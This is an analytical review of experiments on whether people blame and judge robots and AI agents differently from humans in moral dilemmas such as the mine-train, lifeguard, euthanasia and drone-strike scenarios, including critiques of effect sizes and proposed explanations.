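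The Americans made no distinction in permissibility between the robot (54.8%) and the human (56.8%), but among the Japanese students permissibility was higher for the robot (50.6%) than for the human (39.7%). Blame followed the same pattern in both countries. Across the two, people blamed the robot and the human about equally for acting (42.4 and 41.2 points), but blamed the robot more for not acting (23.7 points, compared with 14.3 for the human).

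The gap for not acting was larger in Japan (*d* = 0.42) than in the United States (*d* = 0.24), where it was not statistically reliable on its own. Komatsu and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller American sample, and note that earlier American data for the chute story showed gaps of 0.42 and 0.43. One country's participants were students with an average age of 21 and the other's were online workers with an average age of 37, so age or occupation, as well as culture, could explain differences in the results.

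### What the asymmetry consists of

In the 2016 paper, "human-robot asymmetry" means that people blame robots more for not acting than for acting, and humans more for acting than for not acting. By 2021, the term means only that people blame robots more than humans for not acting. The averages explain why the definition had to change.

| Experiment | Human: acted / did not act | Robot: acted / did not act | Extra blame for acting, human minus robot |
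|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, second experiment | 60 / 12 | 40 / 29 | 37 |
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, neutral wording, machine-like robot | 47.9 / 27.8 | 24.0 / 31.4 | 27.5 |
| Same paper, second experiment | 18.1 more for acting | 13.4 more for acting | 4.7 |
| Same paper, third experiment, text only | 53.0 / 22.3 | 26.4 / 26.4 | 30.7 |
| Same paper, third experiment, machine-like robot | 49.9 / 32.2 | 33.6 / 38.7 | 22.8 |
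| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan, switch story | 38.3 / 22.0 | 36.3 / 30.4 | 10.4 |
| Same paper, both countries, chute story | 41.2 / 14.3 | 42.4 / 23.7 | 8.2 |

The gap in the last column shrinks from 37 points to about 10. New effects often shrink in later studies, because small first studies are more likely to attract notice if chance has exaggerated their results. In the earlier experiments, much or most of the gap came from acting, for which people blamed the human 16 to 27 points more than the robot. In the 2021 experiments, people blamed the two almost equally for acting, and the whole gap came from not acting.

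Part of this shift may come from which participants were included. Komatsu and colleagues left out participants who refused to treat the robot as a moral agent, whereas the 2016 averages appear to include them. Many of those people set the robot's blame to zero. If a third of the people who judged the machine-like robot in the first 2016 experiment had done this, the others would have given it about 36 points on average for acting and 47 for not acting, compared with overall averages of 24 and 31. The human would then receive only 12 points more blame than the robot for acting, and the robot 19 points more than the human for not acting. That is much closer to the 2021 pattern, although it doesn't remove the difference for acting.

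The claim about norms also had to change. In the published version of their chapter (2021), Scheutz and Malle state that people impose the same norms on artificial and human agents when asked how each should decide. A 2025 paper by Malle and others, covering thirteen studies, reportedly finds that people apply similar norms to both but blame humans less than robots for not acting. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) also summarises the research as showing similar norms but, under some conditions, different blame.

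The 2015 subtitle was too strong. Two of the three findings behind it, the gap in permissibility and the reversal in wrongness, were unreliable in the United States. The difference in blame lasted, but people can blame two agents differently even if they hold them to the same norm, because blame also depends on what they think about each agent's reasons and abilities.

People do not apply quite the same norms to robots and humans. Japanese participants gave the robot about 10 points more permission to act than the human in both experiments, and Chu and Liu (2023) found that people could regard certain decisions as morally acceptable if a robot rather than a human made them. Averaged over both countries, the chute story produced a gap in the same direction (52.4% for the robot and 45.4% for the human), but it was not reliable (*p* = .15). Studies have shown that the difference is small and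 depends on the story and the country, but not that it is zero. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Malle, Scheutz and their co-authors. Komatsu and colleagues cite a study by Hristova and Grinberg that seems to agree with their findings in several respects, but its sample was small.

### Whether sympathy explains it

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may have more to do with humans than with robots. Most readers can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to kill a man. They understand why the repairman held back, so they blame him less, even if they think it would have been permissible to act. They find it harder to imagine why a robot would hold back, so they don't reduce its blame in the same way. In the path model, readers supply a reason that partly justifies the human's choice but not the robot's.

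This explanation shows how people could blame humans and robots differently while holding both to the same norms, since a person can sympathise with someone who fell short of a norm and still accept the norm. It also predicts that sympathy for somebody who cannot bring himself to kill should lower his blame for not acting but not his blame for acting, as happened in both 2021 experiments. The explanation does not account for why participants in 2015 blamed the human 20 points more than the robot for acting.

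The strongest evidence comes from people who thought the agent was permitted to open the chute and then learned that it had not opened it. They blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human (*d* = 0.53), in both countries. Komatsu and colleagues say these participants saw not acting as a norm violation, which would mean they excused the human for a failure they held against the robot. But a person who calls an act permissible may think not acting is permissible too. To find people who saw a violation, the researchers would have had to ask whether the agent *should* open the chute.

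If sympathy depends on resemblance, the 2016 drawings give the sympathy explanation some support, since people blamed the humanlike robot in the same pattern as a human. But they also blamed the AI in that pattern, and they seem unlikely to sympathise more with a console than with a robot that has a body. The Japanese data are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 10, Japanese students rated robots' capacity for fear, pain and joy at 3.45, while American students rated it at 2.17. If people spare an agent because they can imagine its distress, the Japanese students should have spared the robot more and shown a smaller asymmetry, but their asymmetry was larger. This is only a moderate objection, because 3.45 is still a low rating, and people may credit robots in general with some feeling without thinking of it when they judge this one.

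The main rival explanation is that people judge machines mostly by outcomes, the pattern that Zhang and colleagues tested. If so, people should blame a robot more for letting four people die than for killing one. The results for the machine-like robot in 2016 fit this explanation, as does the lower blame for the robot that acted in 2015. The 2021 results do not fit, because in the chute story people gave the robot 42.4 points of blame for killing one person and 23.7 for letting four die, and blamed it no less than the human for acting. The number of deaths may count for somewhat more when people judge a robot than when they judge a human, but they clearly do not judge a robot by that number alone.

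Readers may also see a robot's failure to act as a malfunction. In the story, the robot "recognizes" what will happen to the train, so someone who expects machines to do whatever their calculations recommend might conclude that this one is defective. A human in the same position may have panicked, and people forgive panic. This would produce the same ratings as sympathy, but readers would blame the robot because they expected it to be competent rather than because it lacks feeling.

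Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the agent's reason for not acting. If the repairman leaves the switch alone because he doesn't care about the men on the train, people should no longer sympathize with him and should blame him at least as much as the robot. If the robot doesn't act because it gives great weight to not killing anyone, people who would otherwise have taken its inaction for a malfunction should blame it less. Researchers could also ask how difficult the decision was for each agent. The difference in blame should be largest among people who think it was hard for the human and easy for the robot.

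*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* points out that this asymmetry is a practical problem for a robot that advises people, because the robot may have to choose whose blame to minimise. In the 2021 averages, the human and the robot both got less blame for leaving the chute closed, so a robot designed to minimise blame for either of them would recommend letting the four miners die.

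## Dilemmas in which people want a machine to choose differently

A common summary of this research is that people want utilitarian machines. A utilitarian choice here is the one that does the most good in total, usually by saving the most lives. The idea comes partly from the first mine-train results and from a worldwide survey by Awad and others (2018). *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in that survey preferred self-driving cars to save the greater number, even at the expense of the passengers.

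A preference about cars alone does not show that people want a machine to choose differently from a human, since most people would also like a human rescuer to save as many lives as possible. Differences in blame do not show it either, as the mine-train studies made clear. Researchers often write that people "expect" a machine to be utilitarian, but this may mean only that people predict it will be, not that they want it to be.

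### Acting or standing by

In the mine-train dilemma, as in the usual trolley problem, the agent can save the greater number only by acting. Participants who want robots to save the most lives will therefore give the same answers as participants who dislike robots that do nothing. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that a robot that does nothing in an emergency may make people wonder why anyone gave it the job.

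*Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* partly supports the idea that people want machines to choose differently. It compared a human, a humanoid robot and an automated system in dilemmas where one person's death was either a side effect of saving others or the means of saving them. Participants thought it more permissible for the artificial agents to sacrifice one person than to do nothing. But they rated acting as more right and less blameworthy than inaction only when the death was a side effect.

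Another set of results is evidence against the slogan. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Yuyan Zhang and others ran three experiments with undergraduates in China. Hedrih (2023) describes them in *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*. In the first, 195 students read about a human or an AI that either diverted a trolley from five people towards one or left it alone. Whichever choice the agent made, they rated it as more moral when the agent was human, and they blamed the AI more. Averaged over both agents, diverting the trolley and leaving it alone were rated about equally. In the second experiment, the agent could stop the trolley only by pushing somebody off a footbridge. The 194 participants condemned pushing equally for the human and the AI.

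The third experiment gave 236 students one dilemma of each kind. This time, ratings of how moral or wrong the choices were did not differ between agents, but participants still considered the AI's conduct in the trolley case less permissible and more blameworthy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people react so strongly to a man being pushed to his death that they hardly notice who did it. In the trolley case, they think, people are calm enough to consider the agent and conclude that an AI should not be making moral decisions. If so, the students objected to the AI making the decision at all, as Bigman and Gray's participants did, rather than wanting it to follow a different norm.

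The studies also differ on blame. People blamed the humanoid robot in the first study less than the human, but they blamed the AI in the Chinese trolley case more. The different labels may be part of the reason, since changing the agent's name and appearance also affected the mine-train results.

In medicine, people seem to prefer a machine that leaves things as they are. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people, mostly about unconscious patients. Participants approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's, but the difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support. This fits poorly with the idea that people simply dislike robots that fail to act. It also fits poorly with the idea that people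 want machines to judge by consequences, because the usual arguments for ending treatment, such as cutting short pointless suffering, are largely about consequences.

The difference also disappeared when the doctor ended a life more directly, such as by giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator at the patient's demand. Laakasuo and colleagues think the patient's autonomy matters more than a reluctance to let machines kill, which should have made the gap wider for an injection. Sundvall and colleagues describe a similar result from earlier work on nursing, in which people judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human one for medicating a patient by force, but at least as favourably for refusing to.

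People could judge machines differently in these cases without holding them to a separate norm. In two of the euthanasia experiments, people's doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself partly accounted for their lower approval. Someone who believes that doctors should withdraw treatment only from hopeless cases, and suspects that an AI is worse at recognising them, will approve less of the AI's decision while applying the same rule to the human doctor and the AI.

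### Guilty and innocent victims

Sundvall and colleagues avoided the problem of inaction by writing a dilemma in which the agent has to act either way. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the water and drift apart, and a human or robot lifeguard has time to reach only the fisherman or the pair. Saving the pair is the utilitarian choice. Saving the fisherman follows a norm the researchers call folk justice, the feeling that the innocent should not suffer for what the guilty did.

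In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of the rescue on a seven-point scale. When the robot was the rescuer, approval was about one point higher for saving the fisherman than for saving the drunk pair (*d* = 0.60). For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and not reliable. So participants who read about the robot preferred the choice that saved fewer people, the opposite of what the slogan predicts.

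The next two experiments, with 186 and 266 visitors to a Helsinki library, varied the robot's body and mind. An android that could think for itself lost approval for saving the pair, but a hovering drone that only followed its programming did not. When the researchers swapped the descriptions, so that the drone could think and the android could not, both robots lost approval. Either a human shape or an independent mind therefore seems enough to make people stricter. However, the comparison between agents had a *p*-value of about .04 in each of the first three experiments, just under the usual .05 threshold, so each is weak evidence by itself. A fourth experiment, with 446 people and only one drunk boater, found no reliable difference between humans and robots, perhaps because saving the innocent man no longer meant losing an extra life.

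The researchers also put the robot version on the website of Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, where about 19,000 people answered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated saving the fisherman 6.32 for acceptability and saving the drunk pair 2.94. When a motor failure caused the crash and nobody was at fault, the ratings were 4.93 for saving the fisherman and 5.10 for saving the pair, so whether the robot saved one life or two made little difference to their ratings. But the respondents were volunteers who always saw the drunk version first, and the survey had no human lifeguard for comparison.

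Three larger, preregistered experiments varied who was drunk. Each participant rated both possible rescues. The table gives the acceptability of the android's choice minus the acceptability of the same choice by the human, in points on the seven-point scale.

| The lifeguard saves | Norm broken | English speakers | Czechs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guilty person instead of two innocent ones | Both | −0.69 | −0.76 |
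| Two guilty people instead of one innocent one | Saving the innocent | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| One person instead of two, all equally guilty or innocent | Saving more people | −0.49 | not tested |
| Two people instead of one, all equally guilty or innocent | Neither | −0.05 | not tested |

The English-speaking participants (912 for the first two rows and another 915 for the last two) judged the android more harshly than the human only when it saved the smaller number. That column alone supports the slogan rather well. The 811 Czechs also rated the android lower for saving the guilty pair, as the Finns had.

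When Sundvall and colleagues pooled their experiments, they got a different result again. The preference for saving the innocent was stronger when a robot was choosing than when a human was (standardised effects of 1.46 and 1.15), while the preference for saving more people was about the same for both (0.93 and 0.78). The first difference was no longer significant under another statistical model, so it is unclear which of the two norms people apply more strictly to robots. For both kinds of agent, people preferred saving the innocent over the guilty and two people over one, and whether people were guilty mattered more than how many were saved.

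People judged robots and humans differently mainly after a bad choice. Across the experiments, they approved less of a robot than of a human for saving the guilty (effect 0.29), but not reliably less for saving the innocent (0.06). Sympathy for the human could explain this pattern, as it might in the mine dilemma. But the lifeguard acts in every version, so participants would have to sympathise with mistaken choices as well as with a failure to act.

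Participants rated choices that the lifeguard had made or might make. They weren't asked what it *should* do, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about norms. When everyone was drunk, participants still preferred the lifeguard to save two people rather than one. Sundvall and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that people wanted to protect the innocent more than to punish the guilty.

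### Promises, parents and other people's money

Few household robots will ever have to choose between drowning men. Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, compared the mine train dilemma with three domestic ones. Thirty students in Freiburg talked with Immanuel, a humanoid robot head that an experimenter secretly controlled. Immanuel described robot "colleagues" who had faced hard decisions and asked what each colleague should do, so the answers are ought judgments. It then revealed each colleague's decision, and the students rated the colleague's blame on an 11-point scale, which the table shows as 0 to 100.

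| Option counted as utilitarian | Students who wanted it | Median blame for choosing it | Median blame for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the train towards one miner to save four | 24 of 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Tell an old man, falsely, that the robot will be scrapped unless he exercises | 16 of 30 | 35 | 10 |
| Give an orphanage 10 euros that a cashier handed over by mistake | 3 of 30 | 70 | 0 |
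| Let a child watch a film that the parent has forbidden | 2 of 30 | 80 | 0 |

Wächter and Lindner added up the median blame scores for three imaginary robots. The total was 215 for a utilitarian robot, 60 for one that followed familiar rules such as "do not lie" and "respect your parents", and between 40 and 65 for one that ranked values such as conformity and benevolence, depending on how it broke ties. They concluded that companion robots should probably follow rules or values instead of calculating utility.

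The raw answers are more convincing than the totals. Four fifths of the students wanted the robot to save the four miners, but almost none of them wanted it to keep the cashier's money for a good cause. So people who want a robot to save the most lives in a disaster may not want it to choose the greatest total benefit in a supermarket. The sample was small, though, and the difference in blame was reliable only for the money and the film.

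The totals depend heavily on which choices the researchers called utilitarian. They acknowledge that the money does the same amount of good whether it is returned or donated, but they counted donating it as utilitarian because more people would share it. A careful utilitarian might return the 10 euros, since the cashier would otherwise have to make up the loss, and might respect the parent's ban, since a babysitter that ignores bans soon becomes useless. The third robot's low score was also nearly guaranteed, because the researchers ranked its values using the same blame ratings they then used to score it.

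The experiment's main limitation is that it had no human agents, so it cannot show whether people want robots and humans to behave differently. Most people would presumably want a human babysitter to respect the ban as well. Wächter and Lindner's results are still evidence against the claim that people want robots to be utilitarian everywhere.

### Deciding, advising and enforcing

A machine may also recommend a choice that a person then makes. In decisions about life support, this made little difference. Participants approved less of the AI than of the human doctor, whether the AI decided or only advised.

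*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on moral advice with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first, 1,008 participants gave their own answer to a dilemma and then read the recommendation of a human or an AI advisor. Half of the dilemmas were means-end cases, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people hiding with it. The other half were side-effect cases, such as redirecting poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one person. The utilitarian advisor appealed to "the greater good", while the non-utilitarian advisor said that killing is wrong even if it has good consequences.

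Participants trusted the AI less than the human, whatever it advised. They trusted utilitarian advisors, whether human or AI, less than non-utilitarian ones in the means-end cases and more in the side-effect cases. This largely follows their own opinions, since 42% favoured the sacrifice in the means-end cases and 70% in the side-effect cases. After Myers and Everett adjusted for how closely the advice matched each participant's own answer, people trusted the non-utilitarian advisors slightly more in both kinds of case.

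This helps to resolve a conflict with earlier work. According to Sundvall and colleagues, Starr and others (2021) found that people trusted a robot advisor more if it recommended the sacrifice in a version of the trolley dilemma. Myers and Everett cite a 2019 study by Young and Monroe in which people trusted a self-driving car more if it made the sacrifice. Young and Monroe used a dilemma like the railway switch, where most people favour the sacrifice anyway, and their participants showed the same preference when the driver was human.

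The second experiment, with 1,030 participants, kept the means-end cases and added dilemmas in which the agent kills nobody. For example, a woman could spend a week building houses for the needy or stay with her lonely mother, who is recovering from an operation. Only 22% favoured the utilitarian answer in these added dilemmas. Participants had less trust in advisors who gave that answer, but this distrust disappeared once the researchers adjusted for agreement. Participants still distrusted advisors who endorsed killing after the adjustment, and this distrust was stronger for human advisors than for AIs (*p* = .019). This gives some support to the milder claim that people forgive a machine's utilitarian advice more readily. However, the corresponding difference was not reliable in the first experiment (*p* = .17), which used the same two killing dilemmas.

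Participants in the second experiment found non-utilitarian advice more surprising from an AI and utilitarian advice more surprising from a human. To test these expectations another way, Myers and Everett showed 377 people the answers of four unlabelled advisors to a story about James, whom an armed man orders to kill one colleague or see the rest die in an explosion. One advisor always recommended killing, and another always refused. A third changed its recommendation when the number of people at risk rose from five to a thousand, and the fourth did so when the story was about Julie instead of James. The researchers told participants that at least one advisor was an AI. When asked which was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the advisor that always recommended killing, about twice the share expected from guessing. The advisor that always refused was the most common choice for the human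 (38.2%) and the one people trusted most.

People expect an AI to be utilitarian in the sense of predicting it, but on the whole they trust it less when it is. Myers and Everett raise the possibility that this prediction explains part of people's general distrust of AI. In an earlier version of the experiment, which had no advisor that always recommended killing, participants thought the erratic advisor was the most likely to be an AI. Participants evidently saw AI as both coldly calculating and faulty, and which view they reported depended on the choices the researchers gave them.

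People seem most comfortable with a machine that has no moral decision to make. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) examined what they call moral compliance, which means upholding rules that others have already set, such as checking a clothing company's suppliers against a ban on forced labour. Across five studies, consumers rated AIs more favourably than humans in such roles. The researchers attribute this to people suspecting that a human inspector, but not an AI, may have something to gain by ignoring violations.

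That preference fits the slogan badly, since a utilitarian would sometimes break a settled rule to do more good, and an inspector who does so has failed at the job. The preference is also little help in understanding dilemmas, because a compliance role exists only where the rules already settle what to do. Suppose the AI finds forced labour at a factory, but cancelling the contract would also ruin the factory's free workers, whom the company has promised to protect. The AI can then follow only one of its two rules. People may well trust its lack of greed as much as before, but we can't infer from that trust which rule they would want it to break.

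## Justifications that people assume on an agent's behalf

Most stories in these experiments tell readers what the agent did but not why, so readers supply a reason themselves. Suppose a human carer keeps Martin's secret about his tablets and he dies in the night. A reader may assume that her agency forbids staff to repeat what clients tell them, and blame her less. The same reader may not consider that a robot could have an employer with rules, although the story mentions no employer in either case. The reader will then blame the robot more than the carer, even if he thinks both should have called the nurse. The reason he supplies for the carer is an assumed justification, one that an observer credits to an agent although nobody has offered it.

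Assumed justifications are hard to demonstrate, because people may also blame two agents differently if they think the agents had different duties. A researcher must therefore first show that people expect the same of both. Malle and colleagues tried to do this in the lethal-strike studies, the same three surveys that measured how many people refuse to judge a machine.

### The missile strike

In these surveys, an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot either launches a missile at a terrorist compound, risking a child's life, or cancels the strike, risking a terrorist attack. The human pilot is a member of the armed forces, unlike the repairman in the mine story, who has no apparent superior.

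Malle and colleagues recruited 720 people for Study 1 and analysed the answers of those who accepted that the agent could be judged. These participants blamed the pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but they blamed the machines about equally for either choice. An interaction tests whether two such gaps differ. In an invented example, if people gave a pilot 50 points of blame for cancelling and 28 for launching, and gave an AI 40 and 38, the interaction would compare a gap of 22 points with a gap of 2. The interaction was small in Study 1 (*d* = 0.22) and appeared again in Study 2 (*d* = 0.26).

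In Studies 2 and 3, between 80 and 83% of participants also said the agent should launch, whether it was a human or a machine. This is better evidence that people assign humans and machines the same duties than most of the mine-train research offers, since those experiments usually asked only whether the sacrifice was permissible.

A comparison needs about 650 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22. If Malle and colleagues split their 720 participants evenly among the three agents, about 540 would have remained after excluding those who refused to judge the AI or the drone. One result of this size from such a sample would be weak evidence, but two studies found effects of similar size in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interaction is therefore fairly credible, at least for people who are willing to judge machines, but the explanation for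 it is less certain.

### From equal duties to unequal justifications

Malle and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. People think that the pilot and the machine have the same duty, which is to launch.
2. People nevertheless blame them in different patterns for the same choices.
3. Blame for an intentional act depends on the norm it violates and on the agent's reasons.
4. The norm is the same, so people must be crediting the pilot with different reasons.
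5. The pilot's reasons come from his place in a chain of command, where people do not so readily place a machine.

On this view, a pilot who launches is doing what the military sent him to do and can defend his choice by citing his superiors, while a pilot who cancels gives up that defense and sets his own judgment against theirs. A machine has no such defense for either choice, so people blame it about equally for both.

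People blamed the machine about equally for launching and cancelling, which is puzzling because most of them wanted it to launch and so should have blamed it more for cancelling. A minority with strong feelings could explain this. Suppose 100 people judge an AI that launched, another 100 judge one that cancelled, and 80 in each group think it should launch. Those 80 give it 20 points of blame for launching and 40 for cancelling, while the other 20 give it 90 for launching and 10 for cancelling. The average is (80 × 20 + 20 × 90) / 100 = 34 for launching and (80 × 40 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 34 for cancelling.

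Now suppose the pilot's judges have the same opinions about what he should do, but the minority take his orders into account and give him only 45 for launching. His average for launching falls to 25, against 34 for cancelling. A justification that only the pilot receives is therefore enough to produce a gap, even when the agents have equal duties. Because a justification matters most to people who think the act needs one, the pilot's advantage when he launches should come mainly from the people who said he should have cancelled. Testing this prediction would take a large sample, since fewer than one participant in five gave that answer.

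The inference is weak at its third and fourth steps. Participants asked what the agent should do could answer only "launch" or "cancel", and two people can both answer "launch" with different degrees of conviction. Someone might think that the AI should launch because more lives are at stake, and that the pilot should launch for the same reason and also because soldiers follow orders. A pilot who cancels would then violate two norms, and an AI that cancels would violate only one. The chain of command would still explain the difference in blame, but by adding to the pilot's duties, which contradicts the claim that people hold both to the same norms.

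Readers may also imagine different facts. If an AI cancels a strike, they may suppose that it calculated the child's chance of survival and found it very low, whereas a pilot who cancels may seem to have lost his nerve. They would then blame the pilot more for cancelling, even if they gave no thought to his superiors. Or people may be unsure how to blame a machine and choose a rating with little regard to what it did. The mine-train results count against this, because participants blamed a robot considerably more for one choice than for the other.

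### Removing autonomy and adding authority

Two changes to the story tested the chain-of-command explanation. One dropped the word "autonomous" from the description of the machine. If that word had made people think of the machine as outside any hierarchy, removing it should bring their judgments of the machine closer to their judgments of the pilot. The difference in blame was indeed no longer significant, but only a direct comparison of the two wordings could show that the wording was the reason.

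Even if the wording did matter, the chain of command may not explain why, because dropping "autonomous" may have made the machine seem less capable of choosing as well as more like a subordinate. Dawtry and Callan found that participants saw more agency in a machine labelled an "autonomous robot", and suggest that the label acts like a stereotype, automatically bringing humanlike qualities to mind.

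The other change gave the pilot full authority over the decision. He could no longer shift responsibility to his superiors if he launched, and he defied nobody if he cancelled, so the gap between his blame for launching and for cancelling should have shrunk. It fell from over 20 points to 8.5, but the test gave *p* = .07, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Malle and colleagues also had to use participants from different studies to compare this pilot with the AI. Those participants were not randomly assigned between the two groups, so differences in who signed up, or when, could have affected the result.

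Authority also changes more than the pilot's justification, because a pilot whom the military trusts with such a decision may seem more experienced, or may seem to have thought harder about the child. Malle and colleagues inferred the justifications from the pattern of blame rather than measuring them. The experiment would have been more convincing if it had asked participants why they thought the pilot acted as he did, or how good his reasons were.

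Excluding participants after the fact is less worrying here because including them would probably have pulled the machine's two ratings closer together, and those were already close. The exclusions could still distort the result if people refused more often after one decision than after the other, for instance if people upset by the launch were more likely to write that a computer has no conscience.

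### Orders and ranks outside the strike story

If a chain of command justifies what humans do, its effect should also appear in other settings where people take orders. The nursing studies partly support this. People were harder on a robot than on a human for medicating a patient by force, and the reason may be that they think a hospital's authority justifies a human nurse's actions but not a robot's. However, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, a paper on how a robot's appearance affects moral judgments, reports that people allow both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. If the chain of command were the whole explanation, people should have condemned the human nurse for disobeying, as they condemned the pilot for cancelling the missile strike. Perhaps people excuse disobedience when the order itself seems wrong, as forced medication does to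 many people and the missile strike did to only a few.

Following orders also does not always protect a person from blame. In Dawtry and Callan's story of a military raid, the operator deployed the armed robot on the commanding officer's orders, yet participants blamed him almost as much as the officer. But the operator was responsible for the robot's safe use, so participants may have blamed him for poor supervision rather than for obeying.

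One study suggests that people can place a machine in a hierarchy if something prompts them to. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, had 31 people guide aircraft past a danger zone in a simple computer game. An AI teammate recommended routes, and its avatar wore one, two or three stars. The participants held two stars, so the AI was their subordinate, peer or superior. Gall and Stanton conclude that people trusted human-like and low-ranking teammates more, and accepted more of the blame themselves when the team failed. The sample was small and the failures were not moral choices, but a strike experiment could similarly describe the AI as a junior member of a unit with a named commander. If the chain of command protects the pilot from blame, it should then protect the AI too.

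### Imagining the pilot's position

The lethal-strike paper reappeared in 2019 as a chapter in *Robotics and Well-Being*, where Malle and colleagues kept the explanation that people less readily see machines as part of social structures. In their 2021 review of research on life-and-death decisions, Scheutz and Malle instead say that people grant a human justifications by imagining how that person experienced the situation, and cannot do this for a machine because they cannot imagine its experience.

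Komatsu and colleagues similarly explained the mine-train results as sympathy for a man who cannot bring himself to kill. But the two dilemmas produced opposite patterns. In the mine, people blamed the human less than the robot for refusing to kill one person to save four. In the strike story, people blamed the pilot most for refusing to endanger the child. If readers sympathised with reluctance to kill, they should have blamed the pilot less for cancelling, especially because the potential victim was a child.

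The 2021 account can still explain both cases if readers imagine different things in each. In the railway case, they may imagine the horror of causing a death, and in the pilot's case, his commanders' expectations and the fear of letting an attack happen. The two explanations are then compatible, because the chain of command is part of what readers imagine. But the account predicts little on its own. Researchers would have to find out what readers imagine before using it to predict which choice they will excuse, and none of these experiments measured what readers imagined.

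Research on road accidents offers tentative support for the idea of imagined experience. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* compared human drivers with autonomous vehicles in accident dilemmas and found that people generally judged the human's actions more permissible. It proposes that people can easily imagine being the driver and feeling the same conflict, or that they may make allowance for a split-second decision, but it tested neither explanation. Unlike in the strike studies, people also differed in what they thought each agent was permitted to do, so the result cannot show that people assume different justifications for agents with equal duties.

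People also seem to give machines the benefit of the doubt. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* varied whether stories about humans and robots described the agent's state of mind. Without those descriptions, participants attributed more intention and praise to both agents when an action turned out well than when it turned out badly. The researchers suggest that people fall back on charitable explanations when the story does not mention a guilty mind. If so, whether people assume a good reason on a robot's behalf may depend on how much of the robot's thinking the story describes.

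No independent team seems to have repeated the strike experiment. The study with the most similar setting is *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which used a military scenario in the United States, Japan and Germany. On average, people rated the AI's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. This confirms that many people will judge a military machine, but it does not show whether they judge its choices by a different pattern.

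*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) poses a bigger problem for the general claim. In its two studies, people blamed agents more for violating a norm than for conforming to it, and this difference was the same for humans and machines. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans if they see them as autonomous. In the strike studies, where most people wanted the agent to launch, cancelling was the violation, and only the pilot received more blame for cancelling than for launching. Their result does not refute the strike studies, since an effect that depends on a military hierarchy need not appear where there is none. But it suggests that assumed justifications depend on the situation and are not a standing advantage that humans have over machines.

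Scheutz and Malle conclude from their review that if people fail to infer a machine's justifications, the machine will have to state them. What it should state depends on which explanation is right. If people overlook the machine's place in a hierarchy, an AI could tell them that its commander had approved the strike. If they excuse the pilot because they can imagine his fear, telling them about the orders would not lead them to excuse the AI in the same way, and they would find it hard to believe an AI that said it was afraid.

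## Justifications that a robot gives for its choice

A robot can state its reason instead of leaving people to guess it. Suppose the care robot has told the nurse about Martin's tablets, and his sister thinks it should have kept its promise. If the robot tells her that his life mattered more than the secret, she learns which norm it put first. She may still think it chose wrongly, so a justification is best tested by whether it reduces blame from people who disagree with the choice.

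In three experiments with 3,596 participants in total, Phillips and Malle compared a robot's justifications for its actions with mere explanations of why it acted (*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, 2025). Justifications did more than explanations to reduce moral disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even when participants directly disagreed with what the robot had done.

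The newer wording, "more than", is milder than the claim Malle and Phillips made in 2023. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier work as showing that justifications based on normative principles preserved trust and reduced blame, in contrast to correct causal explanations. The newer wording allows that explanations may help a little, which seems plausible because listeners can supply the missing norm themselves.

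The three experiments had 3,596 participants, or about 1,200 each on average. An experiment with 1,200 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about *d* = 0.16 between two equal groups, or about 0.28 between any two of six equal groups. This result is therefore less likely to be due to chance than some of the early mine-train findings. But a large sample can also make a tiny difference statistically reliable, and a hospital buying a care robot needs to know how much of the lost trust comes back, not only that justifications work better than explanations.

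### Blaming the act and trusting the robot

Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the norm it violated but appreciate its general ability to make trustworthy decisions. Martin's sister might resent the message to the nurse but still feel comfortable leaving her brother with a robot that weighs promises against lives.

This explains the recovery of trust better than it explains the drop in disapproval. If the justification only improved her opinion of the robot's general competence, she should disapprove of the message as much as before. The path model can explain that drop. Even if she thinks the promise should have come first, she probably agrees that protecting Martin's life is a respectable reason, which should lower her blame without removing it. The justification also makes it less likely that the robot acted for a worse reason, such as a fee that the manufacturer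 might earn for every alert.

Researchers could test the claim about general competence by asking about a different conflict, such as whether Martin's sister would let the robot decide what to tell his landlord about a fall in the bathroom. She should trust the robot more with this decision if its justification raised her opinion of its judgment, but her answer should stay the same if the justification only made one message seem less bad.

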